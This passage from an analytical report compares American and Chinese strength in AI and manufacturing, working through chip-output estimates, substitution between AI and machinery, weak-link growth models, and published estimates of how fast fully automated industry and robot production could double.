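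On that measure the United States is well ahead. Fedasiuk estimates that the American system, which relies on factories abroad, makes about 20 times as much compute as China's. By 2028 China could meet a third of its own demand, and the American lead in output could fall to eight times. The two ratios may not be comparable, because Fedasiuk gives the first in compute and the second in "chipsets", and warns that the gap depends on whether one counts chips, the power they draw or their performance. Fedasiuk expects China to produce advanced compute in volume within five or six years and wants American companies to supply the Gulf states, Southeast Asia and other markets before then.

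Other estimates are less favourable to China. CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit* generously assumed that Huawei would produce 4 million AI chips in 2027, but these would equal only about 2 percent of Nvidia's total computing power. Rhodium estimates that China could make enough processor dies for 1.2 million to more than 6 million Huawei chips in 2027, depending on how many dies work and how much factory capacity goes to AI. At CFR's ratio, even 6 million would equal only about 3 percent of Nvidia's output, and a memory shortage could keep Huawei from finishing that many.

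Chips therefore support the claim that factories matter, but for now the advantage lies with the United States and its partners. Chips also show that production volume is an incomplete measure of manufacturing strength. China has the world's largest manufacturing sector and has spent years trying to make advanced chips, yet it still lacks some of the necessary machines and skills.

### Rhodium's eight layers

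Rhodium Group compares the two sides across eight layers of technology, from raw materials to finished applications. It converts market shares into scores from 0 to 4. The American side is a bloc it calls the G7+, which includes the G7, the rest of the European Union, South Korea, Taiwan, Norway, Australia, Mexico and Israel.

| Layer | Rhodium's verdict | Supporting evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Critical raw materials | China dominant | China is the leading refiner of 19 out of 20 strategic materials |
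| Energy | China leads | China could power more than twice the US's projected data-centre capacity in 2030 |
| Semiconductors | G7+ dominant | TSMC has over 11 times as much advanced capacity as Huawei and its chipmaking partner SMIC |
| Cloud infrastructure | G7+ dominant | US AI companies outspent Chinese ones by ten to one on data centres in 2025 |
| AI models | Parity | Chinese models trail by 3 to 14 months but had 41% of downloads on Hugging Face, a model-sharing platform, in 2025 |
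| Connectivity | G7+ slight edge | Huawei and ZTE have made about half of 5G radio equipment sales outside China and the G7 since 2018 |
| Connected devices | China dominant | China has made more consumer electronics than all other countries combined for over 15 years |
| Applications and services | G7+ dominant | No Chinese company earns over $1 billion a year from online business software |

China's lead in devices has lasted even though its factory wages have risen to more than twice Vietnam's. China's share of smartphone exports fell only from 50 to 47 percent between 2017 and 2023, despite efforts to move production elsewhere. Taiwan and South Korea lost much of their electronics assembly as they grew richer, but China has kept its own while moving into more valuable work. Rhodium credits China's dense supplier networks, good logistics and many local engineers.

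The bloc comparison makes the United States look stronger than it is, since it would score much lower on its own. Rhodium concludes that only a coalition can match China's scale, and that China is the only country with a credible path to supplying almost the whole range alone. How much this matters depends on whether the coalition stays together, and Rhodium acknowledges that the coalition's members don't coordinate their policies well today.

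The finding of parity in AI models is also less relevant to an intelligence explosion than it looks. Downloads show how widely companies use Chinese models, but a lead of a few months at the frontier could matter more if AI began to speed up its own development. Rhodium lists such self-improvement among the developments that could increase the American compute advantage. Its scores describe today's markets, so they are better evidence of who would profit from the ordinary spread of AI than of who would win after a sudden jump in capabilities.

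### Can a country have too many factories?

Overcapacity means factories can make more than customers will buy at prices that cover the cost. Critics of China's industrial policy see overcapacity as a waste, because the country could have used the money, steel and labour elsewhere. Subsidies equalled 8 percent of Chinese companies' revenue in 2024, compared with 4 percent for companies in European OECD countries, according to DGAP. Some of that money may keep factories open that would otherwise close.

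Weak demand at home adds to the problem. Rhodium Group argues that China can create value beyond the model layer only if it has access to foreign markets. If the G7+ countries kept out Chinese robots, vehicles and network equipment on security grounds, some of China's factories could stand idle, which would leave less profit for research and new machines. China's manufacturing lead would then add less to its economic growth than the size of the lead suggests.

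But capacity that loses money can still have strategic value. China has recently added about 100 gigawatts of coal power a year, although most of its coal plants run well under half the time. Rhodium thinks China could quickly power many more data centres, mainly because of these plants. Subsidies have also helped to create competitive companies. DGAP credits the subsidies with fostering China's two largest memory-chip makers, YMTC and CXMT. YMTC had 13 percent of the world market for NAND storage chips in early 2026. CXMT's share of the world's capacity for DRAM, the standard working memory in computers, has risen from 10 to over 16 percent since 2024.

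Cheap exports can also drive foreign competitors out of business. Fedasiuk expects China to try with compute what it did with solar cells and electric vehicles, subsidising production, undercutting competitors and raising prices once they have gone. Something similar may be happening with older types of chips, which make up nearly 90 percent of chips sold. China's share of their production rose from about 17 percent in 2015 to 40 percent in 2025. A humanoid robot might contain about 1,000 of these chips, so a country could lead in AI processors and still depend on China for the rest of the robot's electronics.

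Whether overcapacity helps in a race depends on what the idle factories can make. A power station can supply a steelworks one week and a data centre the next. A phone factory would need new tools, parts and training before it could make missiles, so a government that wanted missiles might do better to build a missile factory. Weak consumer demand would matter less in a war, when the state buys much of the output, or if automated factories used most of their output to build more factories.

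## How much can AI add without more machines and factories?

America leads in AI and China in machines, so much of the race depends on how far AI can make up for missing machines. Drivers and vans are complements, meaning that more of one adds little unless the other grows too, so ten drivers who share one van deliver hardly more than two would. The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input can replace another. At zero, the inputs work only in fixed proportions. Below 1, the scarcer input limits output, however plentiful the other becomes. At 1 or above, enough of one input can make up for any shortage of the other.

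A standard formula makes this precise:

Y = (0.5·K^ρ + 0.5·C^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Y is output, K is physical capital such as machines and factories, and C is cognitive work by people or AI. The parameter ρ (rho) sets the elasticity, which equals 1/(1 − ρ). An elasticity of 0.5 means ρ is −1. As the elasticity approaches 1, ρ approaches 0 and the formula approaches √(KC).

Suppose country A leads in AI, with 100 units of cognitive work and 1 unit of capital, while country B has 10 units of cognitive work and 2 of capital. At an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, A produces 1.98 and B produces 3.33. At an elasticity of 1, A produces 10 and B produces 4.47. Changing the elasticity alone reverses which country produces more.

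| Elasticity | Output of A (C = 100, K = 1) | Output of B (C = 10, K = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.35 | 2.67 |
| 0.5 | 1.98 | 3.33 |
| 0.72 | about 4 | about 4 |
| 1 | 10 | 4.47 |

When the elasticity of substitution between AI and machinery is 0.5, country A already gets almost all the output it can from its one unit of capital. Infinite cognitive work would raise its output only from 1.98 to 2, while a second unit of capital would raise it to 3.92. The two countries produce the same output at an elasticity of about 0.72, so A can match the other country only if AI is a fairly good, though not perfect, substitute for machinery.

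The result also depends on how plentiful cognitive work is in both countries. Suppose the United States has seven times as much cognitive work as China, roughly its lead in compute, and China has 1.6 times as much capital. With American capital and Chinese cognitive work each set at 1 unit and the elasticity still at 0.5, the United States produces 1.75 and China 1.23. If AI makes cognitive work ten times as plentiful in both countries, China produces 2.76 and the United States 1.97. The units are arbitrary, so the example shows only the direction of the effect, which is that a lead in AI matters less, and capital more, as cognitive work becomes plentiful in both countries.

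### Weak links

*Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) argues that even very capable AI will be slow to change the economy. It treats production as a long list of tasks. A good enough machine can fully replace a worker in any one task, but the tasks cannot easily replace one another (their elasticity of substitution is low), so the scarcest tasks, called weak links, limit total output. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) gives the example of a computer that inverts matrices very quickly while people still decide which matrix to invert.

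Jones and Tonetti first applied this model to American data from 1950 to 2023. Standard statistics do not record which tasks machines do, so the economists had ChatGPT's Deep Research tool list the essential tasks in each industry and estimate how far machines had taken them over in each decade. By this measure, machines did about a third of tasks in American business in 1950 and about four-fifths in 2023. They then asked what would have happened if machines had kept improving but had taken on no new tasks after 1950. This scenario eliminates all productivity growth in the January 2026 version of the paper and 87 percent of it in the March version.

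Their simulations of the future start from this history. In January they assumed an elasticity of 0.5 between tasks and found that automation would raise output only 4 percent above its previous path by 2040, and 19 percent by 2060. In an extreme case, where AI does all cognitive work (which they take to be a third of GDP) with infinite productivity, GDP would rise by 50 percent. In March they lowered the elasticity to 0.3, which reduced the gain in the extreme case to just under 20 percent. With an elasticity of 0.75, GDP in that case would more than triple.

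A 50 percent gain is smaller than China's lead of about 60 percent in manufacturing value added. If the same proportions held inside factories, American industry could have unlimited cognitive work at no cost and still produce less than Chinese industry does today.

But weak links delay rapid growth in this model without ruling it out. The March version includes a case in which machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. Growth then approaches 10 percent a year by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless people must keep doing some essential tasks. In a similar case in Jones's May slides, growth is 13 percent in 2040. Even so, Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), which discusses Jones's work, predicts that the effect on total growth will look modest for years. Most AI researchers and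 company leaders expect a much larger effect, and *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) attributes the disagreement largely to weak links.

In March, Jones and Tonetti cited several low estimates of the elasticity, all below the 0.72 at which country A would draw level. A review of many studies found a mean of 0.3, and two recent papers estimated 0.4 to 0.5 and 0.5 to 0.7. But these estimates are for how easily capital replaces human labour, and the elasticity between machines and AI could be different. The evidence from computers is closer to the question. A chip today has about 50 million times as many transistors as one from the 1970s, yet computers' share of business income fell from 4.3 percent around 2000 to 3.0 percent. If computing could easily replace other inputs, businesses would probably have spent a growing share of their money on it as it became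 cheaper.

The measure of automation is weaker. Jones and Tonetti called their reliance on ChatGPT the key weak link in their January results. They found that freezing automation in 1950 would have eliminated more than all of productivity growth, but when they halved the automation rate, the loss fell to 45 percent. Their historical evidence also comes entirely from an economy in which people did most of the thinking, so it may be a poor guide to one in which they don't.

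Jones adds that weak links can make AI's harms arrive sooner than its benefits, because damage to one link can do great harm. In the example above, at an elasticity of 0.5, destroying half of country B's capital cuts its output by 45 percent, while destroying half of its cognitive work cuts output by only 14 percent. A country with the better AI could therefore use it to do serious damage, perhaps through cyberattacks on power grids or factories, well before it added much to the country's own production.

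### If machines replace all labour

Jones and Tonetti's weak links are tasks that only people can do. In *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, a review of economic theory, Trammell and Korinek (2023, revised 2025) consider what happens when no such tasks remain. Today an economy that only adds machines eventually runs short of people to work with them. If machines could do all the work, total output would be what machines make plus what people make. Growth would then depend on how many machines one machine can build in a year. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, estimates that output could double roughly every year with robots building robots.

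Natural resources would slow this growth, but perhaps not by much. Trammell and Korinek note that less than 5 percent of income goes to resources, and they assume an elasticity of substitution of 1 between resources and other inputs. If a third of income goes to machines and the number of workers is fixed, each percentage point of technical progress supports about 1.5 points of growth in the long run. If 95 percent goes to machines and the rest to resources, each point of progress supports 20 points of growth. The gain would be much smaller if some resource were hard to replace.

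According to the review, automating production would greatly raise growth under almost any standard assumptions. Automating research would speed up the shift to faster growth but might not cause it alone, since research could run into limits of its own. An intelligence explosion may therefore not be enough to win, because the AI leader would still have to get its AI into machines that make other machines. A country with many factories but weak AI would also be held back, because its factories would still need people.

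Full automation could matter strategically before it reached the whole economy. If machines could make machines without human help, a country's industry could grow very fast even while its hospitals and restaurants were still short of staff. Households might notice little improvement, but the country's capacity to build weapons and data centres could multiply.

Some critics of Jones expect this stage soon. The blogger Bayesian Investor argues in *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a response to a talk by Jones, that the elasticity stops mattering once human labour is no longer the weak link. The blogger expects general-purpose robots to match a typical human worker around 2030, and the economy to grow at least 30 percent a year by 2040. Robots arriving on that schedule would be a good reason to doubt the forecasts of slow growth, but a much weaker reason to doubt the case for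 factories. An economy without human workers would still need both chips and steelworks, and extra chips could not replace the steelworks. Bayesian Investor also expects some limits, such as energy, to remain after 2030.

### The short run and the long run

The elasticity is usually higher when people have time to adjust. Within a month, a car plant cannot make up for a missing press with better planning, but over a few years its engineers can change the design of the car, buy different machines or move production elsewhere. Similarly, in Jones and Tonetti's model, capital and labour replace each other more easily when firms can move tasks from workers to machines than when the division of tasks is fixed.

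A country can also change what it invests in. Companies in country A, which has 100 units of cognitive work and 1 of capital, would earn far more by building machines than by buying more chips. The shortage of capital would last only until those machines were built. A low elasticity therefore hurts the AI leader most in a crisis or a short war. Over decades, the speed of construction matters more than the elasticity.

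But more time doesn't always make replacement easier. *AI and Scale* (2026), a study of automation by computer vision, models the fixed cost of training an AI system for a task, which is easier to recover when a firm does the task at large scale. In the model, by 2035 automation reaches 23 percent of American firms, which account for 60 percent of employment, and the elasticity between AI and labour falls from above 1 to below 1. This result doesn't cover AI and machinery, but it is a reason not to treat any elasticity as constant.

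### Getting more out of existing factories

AI could raise physical output before robots are good enough to replace factory workers. *The Industrial Explosion* (Davidson and Hadshar, 2025), a Forethought note, describes how this might work. Workers would wear phones or other devices with cameras and microphones. AI would watch each job, tell the worker what to do next and use data from the whole factory to improve the process. It could also coordinate large projects and change the plan as problems came up. Davidson and Hadshar, who call the note rough, estimate that physical output could rise about tenfold. They multiply 2 for better workers, 3 for better-run firms and 2 for more manual workers, then round 12 down to 10.

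The factor for better workers is high, but some evidence supports it. Studies of mostly manual jobs suggest that workers three standard deviations above average produce 1.6 to 1.9 times as much as the average worker. If performance follows a normal distribution, only about one worker in 740 is that good. To reach this factor, AI would have to raise everyone slightly above that level through advice alone. It could teach technique and prevent mistakes, but not supply strength or years of practice. Many factory workers also have to keep pace with a machine, so working faster would not increase their output.

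Better management has the largest factor, 3, and probably the most uncertain one. Davidson and Hadshar use studies in which firms two standard deviations above average are 1.7 to 3.7 times as productive as the average firm, so 3 is towards the top of the range. Good firms often have better equipment, which AI could not provide by reorganising a bad firm. They may also have better workers, who are already counted in the first factor. Davidson and Hadshar allow for the equipment by using two standard deviations instead of three, but that may not be enough.

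The last factor assumes that people whose office jobs AI has taken over would move into manual work. These people might be easy to find, but finding machines for them would be harder, and the obvious solution is to add night and weekend shifts. A plant that runs 100 hours a week could increase its hours by at most 68 percent, since a week has 168 hours. Steelworks and chemical plants often run day and night already, so extra workers there could help with repairs and maintenance but would add little output.

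Multiplying the factors also overstates the gain because workers and machines are complements. Suppose machines account for a third of income and the elasticity of substitution between labour and machines is 0.5. Doubling both the number of workers and their productivity quadruples effective labour, but with the same machines, output only doubles. If better management then triples the output of workers and machines together, the total gain is sixfold. If management raises it only 1.7 times, the total gain is 3.4-fold. If all the gains, including those from management, acted like extra labour, a tenfold increase in labour would raise output only 2.5 times. A range of 2.5 to 6 therefore seems more reasonable than 10, and the gain in heavy industry might be below 2.5.

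Even a modest gain could matter in the race. American manufacturing would need to grow to 1.6 times its current size to match China's in value added, or about three times to match it in gross output. If the United States had AI good enough to direct factory work and China did not, a 2.5-fold gain would put it ahead in value added but not in gross output. The factories would need more steel, parts and electricity, and some of those parts come from China.

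If China had AI similar to America's, it would benefit more in absolute terms because it has more factories to improve. It might also benefit more in percentage terms. Its factories have fewer robots per worker than American ones, and most are far from the leading edge of digital production, so good AI advice might correct more mistakes. Davidson and Hadshar think companies could in principle start using AI to direct workers quite quickly, since this needs only better software and simple sensors, but regulation and workers' reluctance to accept constant monitoring could slow it down.

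### Can AI invent its way around scarce machines?

People have often escaped a shortage by inventing a substitute. *Explosive growth from substitution* describes how Europe's population, wages and capital stock all grew quickly after 1750. Land rents stayed almost flat, though in an older economy this growth would have made land scarcer and raised rents sharply. Rents probably stayed flat because coal and steam power had replaced much of the energy that once came from farmland and forests. Davidson and Hadshar similarly argue that resource shortages have never capped economic growth, because people used less, found substitutes or improved mining.

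These examples are less encouraging for a country that lacks machines. Europeans reduced their need for land by building mines, pumps and steam engines, which took decades and a great deal of capital. AI might find a substitute for a rare metal, but somebody would still have to build the equipment to make the substitute.

In some kinds of research, AI has already replaced physical equipment. AlphaFold, an AI system that Jones and Tonetti mention as an example of automated research, predicts a protein's shape from its chemical sequence. Scientists used to need laboratory instruments for that, often for months. But AlphaFold learned from structures that laboratories had measured over decades, and companies still need laboratories and factories to turn a prediction into a medicine.

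The chip industry is a harder test, because China has been trying to design around machines it cannot buy. Without the most advanced lithography, its companies make weaker chips and use more of them, and Huawei does not plan to put its stacked circuits into an AI chip until 2030, eight years after the American controls. Substitution is therefore possible, but it has been slow and expensive. Better AI could shorten the design work, but Huawei would still have to manufacture the chips, test them and find out why some fail.

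AI might do more by improving machines than by replacing them. In the example with an elasticity of 0.5, country A would overtake B if new designs and methods made each of its machines about 1.7 times as productive. The incentive to look for such improvements would be strong. Trammell and Korinek expect that once labour no longer limits production, it will usually be worthwhile to develop only technology that makes capital more productive.

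Making machines 1.7 times as productive would take 13 years at the past rate for American business, which is about 4 percent a year in the March version of Jones and Tonetti's model. At the computer industry's past rate of about 10 percent, it would take a little over five years. AI researchers could speed this up, but they would still have to wait for prototypes and tests. Getting from a working prototype to wide use can take even longer. Jones points out that self-driving cars are still spreading more than 20 years after a well-known 2005 race for them. Country B could also adopt the new designs, and it has twice as many machines to improve.

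## How fast could automated industry double in size?

A country that is short of machines can build more of them, but physical output now takes decades to double. The main estimates suggest that fully automated industry could double about once a year with today's technology, although the first doubling would probably take several years. These estimates assume that AI and robots have already replaced the workers, so they are not forecasts of when that will happen.

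### From human workers to robot factories

Davidson and Hadshar divide an industrial explosion into three stages. In the first, AI directs human workers, which they think could raise physical output about tenfold. In the second, robots and other machines replace the workers and build more machines. A network of factories would make parts for machines that make parts for other machines until the whole network had doubled, without any single robot copying itself.

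The third stage is nanotechnology, in which very small machines do the building. Small things generally take less time to build, and small organisms multiply faster than large ones. Bacteria populations can double in hours, fruit flies in days and rats in about six weeks. Davidson and Hadshar conclude that the number of robots might eventually double in days or weeks. That is a guess about physical limits, and nobody has designed such machines. The estimates of about a year are all for the second stage.

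Davidson and Hadshar expect the industrial explosion to start after the intelligence explosion and to run more slowly, because data on physical work is lacking, robots take time to build, and robot technology improves more slowly than AI. The efficiency of robot technology perhaps doubles every one to four years, while AI algorithms take a year or less. The leader in AI might therefore have extremely capable models for some time before it had many more factories.

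### Forethought's two estimates

The first estimate, by Davidson and Hadshar, compares factories' annual output with their value. American manufacturing produced $2.6 trillion of value added in 2022 with $5.4 trillion of physical capital. If all that value added took the form of new factories and machines, it would equal the existing stock after 5.4 ÷ 2.6 = 2.1 years. (Their note prints billions instead of trillions and inverts both formulas, but its results match the correct formulas.) They then shorten the estimate to a year or less, mainly because they think AI control could make factories two to four times as productive.

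The simple division overestimates the doubling time because it ignores compounding. If new machines started work at once and helped to build the next ones, the same figures would give a doubling time of about 17 months. But the division also counts only the capital inside factories, which makes the estimate too short. New machines also need ore, transport and electricity, and a power station needs a lot of capital for each dollar of output.

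The second estimate starts from a humanoid robot that costs $100,000. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot could work three times as many hours and, under AI control, might get twice as much done per hour. It would then do $240,000 worth of work a year and pay for itself in five months.

Five months is too short, because the cost of the robot includes only a small charge for the factory that made it. Companies might spread the cost of a factory over ten years. If the number of factories had to double every year, they would have to recover that cost in one year, which would make the charge per robot ten times as large. Building factories faster also costs more. For these reasons, Davidson and Hadshar raise the estimate to between one and two years. They then lower it to about one year because AI would replace the engineers and managers whose pay is part of the robot's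 cost.

The agreement between the two estimates is weaker evidence than it looks, since both include a guess that AI would at least double productivity. The note is also inconsistent. Its main text gives a doubling time of about a year, while its appendix concludes "a few years". Solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have each doubled about every two years when demand was high. The number of robots in the world most recently took six years to double, but people built those, and demand was far lower than it would be for a robot that could do any manual job.

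### Binder's input-output method

*The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), by Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, includes the mines and power stations that Forethought's first estimate leaves out. It uses input-output tables, in which the US government records what each industry buys from every other. Aluminium smelters, for example, buy electricity and ore. Companion tables list the buildings and equipment each industry owns. The economist Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s. In 1945 he used it to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and came within a couple of percentage points, according to Binder.

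From these tables Binder calculates the von Neumann growth rate, the fastest rate at which an economy can grow if it reinvests everything it produces. The calculation balances each industry's output against its uses:

x = A·x + D·x + g·B·x

Here x is the output of every industry and g is the growth rate. For each dollar of yearly output, A is the materials and services used up, D is the replacement of worn-out equipment, and B is the capital needed. With a single industry, g is (1 − A − D) ÷ B. Suppose that producing $100 of goods a year uses up $50 of materials and $5 of equipment, and requires $80 of buildings and machines. That leaves $45 for expansion, and 45 ÷ 80 gives a growth rate of 0.56 a year. Binder calculates the growth rate for 398 industries together, which also shows what mix of industries grows fastest.

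Binder assumes that robots and data centres replace all workers, that each robot body costs $30,000, and that production methods otherwise stay as they were in 2017. If plants run as many hours as they do now, output grows at a continuously compounded rate of 0.56 a year, so it rises by 75 percent in a year and doubles in about 15 months. If plants ran around the clock, with normal stops for maintenance, the rate would be 0.79 and output would double in about 11 months.

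| What the calculation includes | Rate at current utilisation | Doubling time | Rate with plants running around the clock | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 0.61 | 14 months | 0.85 | 10 months |
| Plus the cost of robots and data centres | 0.56 | 15 months | 0.79 | 11 months |
| Plus higher mining and energy costs | 0.51 | 16 months | 0.70 | 12 months |
| Plus construction lags | 0.45 | 18 months | 0.59 | 14 months |
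| Plus household consumption | 0.23 | 36 months | 0.32 | 26 months |

The cost of robots and computing makes little difference to the doubling time unless it is far higher than Binder assumes. At ten times the assumed cost, output would still double in just over two years at current utilisation. Consumption matters more than anything else in the table, because whatever households use cannot go into new factories. In a later article, Binder says that an economy reinvesting half its output would double every 20 months. That is faster than the last row of the table, and seems to leave out most of the slowdown from depletion and construction lags.

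Metals would slow growth only slightly. Mining is about 1 percent of output, iron is plentiful, and aluminium can replace copper in most electrical equipment. Oil is a bigger problem, since an economy that grew fourfold would use up most of what remains. Binder estimates that, with plants running around the clock, the growth rate would be 0.50 for an economy powered entirely by nuclear energy and 0.45 for one powered by solar panels with four hours of battery storage. The solar figure is optimistic because, as Binder accepts, four hours of storage is too little for a reliable supply.

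A country can also run short of minerals that are plentiful in the ground. Many forecasts of humanoid robot production acknowledge that rare-earth magnets could become a bottleneck, according to Policy Gradients' *The Robot Boom Has a Magnet Problem*. Binder accounts for the cost of mining more dysprosium, one of the rare earths in these magnets, but not for the possibility that China will refuse to sell it.

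### Why the first doubling takes longer

The American economy makes too few of the goods that an industrial explosion needs. Machinery accounts for 1.1 percent of output today but 17 percent in the fastest-growing mix of industries, and primary metals account for 0.6 percent today but 6.7 percent in that mix. Shops and hospitals cannot switch to making machine tools, so the country would first have to enlarge the industries that build machines.

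Binder modelled this change while keeping consumption at its present level. The model uses energy output as a measure of the whole economy, because every industry needs energy and power stations are slow to expand. Energy output takes 4.3 years to double at current utilisation and 2.4 years if plants run around the clock.

Those figures assume that new factories start producing at once. In practice, the steel and machines used to build a factory yield no output until it is finished, and this construction lag matters more the faster the economy grows. At a growth rate of 0.8 a year, the rest of the economy would more than double during a two-year project. With realistic lags and some growth in consumption, Binder finds that energy output would take roughly four to five years to double, even with plants running around the clock. In one such case, where the economy reinvests half its output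 and new capital takes six months to come into use, the first doubling takes 4.3 years and the second takes 2.3.

This stage would probably favour China. Manufacturing is already a much larger part of its economy, so China should need less time to build up its machine-making industries. The long-run growth rate does not depend on the starting mix, so the benefit would come mainly in the first few years. The United States could shorten its transition by importing more machines, but Binder's model caps trade at its present level.

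China also builds faster. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), a study for Epoch AI, estimates that with enough money and demand, a new robot factory would take six to nine months to build in China and two years or more in most Western countries. Materials arrive throughout construction, so on average they go unused for about half the building time. In Binder's model, an average delay of three months for buildings gives a growth rate of 0.70 per year, and a delay of one year gives 0.59, before depletion and consumption. If two countries started with equal output and differed only in building time, the faster builder would have about 1.7 times the output of the other after five years.

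That gap might not last. American companies can convert an existing car plant in six to ten months, which helps as long as there are suitable plants. Robots could also speed up American construction, but only if permit rules allow it to start.

### How many robots by 2030?

Denain and Rivière use the supply chain to estimate how many humanoid robots the world could make if robots became able to do most manual work at the end of 2027 and demand for them jumped. They think the world could clearly make 1.5 to 3 million a year by the end of 2030. They consider 5 to 10 million plausible if suppliers expand aggressively and factories open on schedule, and think anything above 15 million would require unusual luck. Companies made about 16,000 in 2025.

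The scarcest parts are reducers, the gears in a robot's joints. A humanoid needs 20 to 40 of them. World production of two of the main types is enough for only about 500,000 humanoids a year, even if all of it went to humanoids. But reducers are much easier to make than chips, because they don't need clean rooms or nanometre precision. Denain and Rivière think production could grow 10 to 30 times after a jump in demand. To make 10 million humanoids a year, companies would also need about 20 plants the size of Tesla's in Texas.

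These figures roughly fit Binder's model, in which the number of robots passes 20 million about four years after full automation begins. If production reached 5 to 10 million a year after three years and doubled again in the fourth, companies would have built very roughly 10 to 20 million robots by the end of that year. Denain and Rivière assume that human managers and workers run the factories, and they leave out robots that help build robots. Their estimate therefore supports Binder's account of the early build-out but does not test the annual doublings that follow.

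Ten million robots would be a large but not overwhelming workforce. If each did the work of four people by running day and night, they would replace 40 million workers, about a third of the number in Chinese manufacturing.

Wartime production shows how much faster output of one product can grow than industry as a whole. American output of fighter planes was rising by 25 percent a year before the country mobilised for the Second World War. It then grew 2.8-fold a year, doubling about every eight months. Manufacturers did this partly by converting car factories to military production. Conversion is fast because it takes machines, steel and workers from other uses, which also means it cannot go on for long. In an industrial explosion, Binder found, reusing existing buildings and equipment would bring forward the first doubling of energy output by a few months at most, because much of the stock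 is housing or is still in use.

### Would the doublings speed up?

Growth would accelerate if robots became cheaper as companies made more of them. Davidson and Hadshar looked for learning curves, which show how many times production must double before the cost of a product halves. It takes about three doublings for the American economy, 1 to 2.5 for hardware industries and 2 to 10 for energy. Computer chips are a well-known exception, at only 0.2. The investment firm ARK Invest gives a figure of one for robots but has not published its data.

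From this evidence, Davidson and Hadshar guess that the number of robots would double between one and five times before the growth rate doubled. Suppose the first doubling took a year and the doubling time then shrank steadily, halving after every three doublings. Ten doublings, a thousandfold increase, would take about 4.4 years, compared with ten years at a constant rate. If the doubling time halved only after every five doublings, they would take about 5.8 years.

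The same arithmetic cannot hold indefinitely, because with three doublings for each halving, it gives an infinite number of robots in just under five years. Growth would slow long before then, most likely because some input had not become cheaper or faster to make. Davidson and Hadshar acknowledge that their calculation leaves out the factories and infrastructure around the robots.

Binder finds that automated industry could grow faster without any new inventions. Factories could drop the offices and services that exist only for human workers, and they could use cheaper machines that wear out sooner, because a machine designed to last 30 years is a poor investment when the economy doubles every year. These changes would cut the doubling time to between four and eight months. Construction lags matter much more at such speeds, however, because a factory that takes six months to build cannot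 help double the economy in four months.

### Would chips hold everything back?

Every robot needs computing power, and chip factories are among the hardest factories to expand. In *Why AGI May Not Significantly Accelerate Chip Manufacturing*, an engineer who develops AI for a Samsung chip plant in the United States considers AI that can do all office work at ten times human speed. Even with capable humanoid robots too, the engineer expects growth in advanced chip capacity to rise only from 14 percent a year to 17 or 18 percent. At that rate, capacity would double in a little over four years.

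The engineer argues that the delays come from physical processes rather than thinking. An extreme ultraviolet lithography machine takes four to five months to assemble, plus time to install. A silicon wafer can spend months going through thousands of process steps. Nobody can fully simulate how these steps affect one another, so engineers have to run real wafers to find out why chips fail. AI could learn more from each trial but could not make the trial much shorter. The engineer has direct experience of this work, but calls the forecast a guess and applies it only to the first two or three years.

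Recent plans suggest that the guess is too low. ASML can make about 65 of these machines in 2026 (ASML 2026). It plans to raise that capacity by 30 percent for 2027 and is considering another 30 percent for 2028, which would bring it to about 110. The company is also cutting the time to build and test a machine from about 22 weeks to 15 or 16, according to The Next Web's *ASML plans to build EUV machines 30% faster*. New machines add to those already in use, so chip capacity will grow more slowly than machine production. But high demand alone has produced this expansion, without AI that can do all office work.

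Some of the limits are commercial or human and might ease. CNAS reports that chipmakers hesitate to expand partly because they overbuilt after an earlier surge in demand. Negele, Heim and Ruschhaupt expect a shortage of skilled workers to limit chip production through 2034 (*Scaling Limits to AI Chip Production*). AI might relieve that shortage if it could do those workers' jobs.

Sales of computing power are already growing much faster than chip factories are. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. Better designs can keep increasing the computing power sold for a while. Chipmakers can also give AI a larger share of their capacity, but only until AI chips take up nearly all of it.

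Binder doubts that chips would be a bottleneck, because data centres make up only 0.5 percent of output in the fastest-growing economy. That share depends on how much computing it takes to replace a worker. Binder's central assumption is that a server with eight H100 chips can replace about 130 people. According to Epoch's study of smuggling, the world had the equivalent of about 22 million H100s at the end of 2025, which would be enough to replace about 350 million workers. But the assumption relies on an estimate of the human brain's computing power that spans four orders of magnitude. If each worker needed 100 times as much computing, the same chips could replace only 3.5 million people. Binder also concedes that the model groups industries so broadly that it could miss a shortage of advanced chips.

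A chip shortage would hurt China more than the United States. China had the equivalent of about 1.9 million H100s at the end of 2025, including smuggled chips. Even on Binder's central assumption, those chips could replace only about 30 million workers, a quarter of the country's manufacturing workforce. China could have plenty of factories and robot bodies but too little computing power to run them without people.

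### The last human tasks

Automation will probably not reach every task at the same time. In Jones and Tonetti's account of weak links, a few tasks left to people could hold back everything else. Binder replies that the people freed from other work could do those tasks. If humans still had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before it ran out of workers. That is a little over four doublings, or about five years at one doubling every 14 months. Binder expects AI to learn the remaining tasks in that time.

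The reply works best for tasks that most people can learn quickly. A former office worker could inspect parts after a few weeks of training but could not take over the maintenance of a lithography machine. The limit also falls quickly as more tasks are left to humans. If humans had to do one task in five, production could grow only fivefold. Such a limit would favour China in absolute terms, because it has four times as many people to do the remaining work.

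Economists who doubt that there will be an industrial explosion often point to history. Conversable Economist notes that the internet and other major technologies transformed living standards, yet apparently none of them changed the American economy's long-run growth rate of about 2 percent a year. Binder answers that none of them let companies manufacture workers. This is a good reason to think full automation would be different, but not evidence that it is coming. Vasco Grilo made a similar point when he shared Moorhouse's interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), on an online forum. Grilo thought Binder had shown that an industrial explosion was possible but had said very little about how likely it was.

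### Would Chinese industry grow faster?

Binder could not find reliable Chinese data but expects China's growth rate to be somewhat higher than America's, because Chinese production uses more labour. Cheap robots favour methods that need many workers and few expensive machines. American history supports this reasoning. Binder used tables going back to 1947 to calculate the growth rate with free labour, which has more than halved since then as companies replaced workers with machinery.

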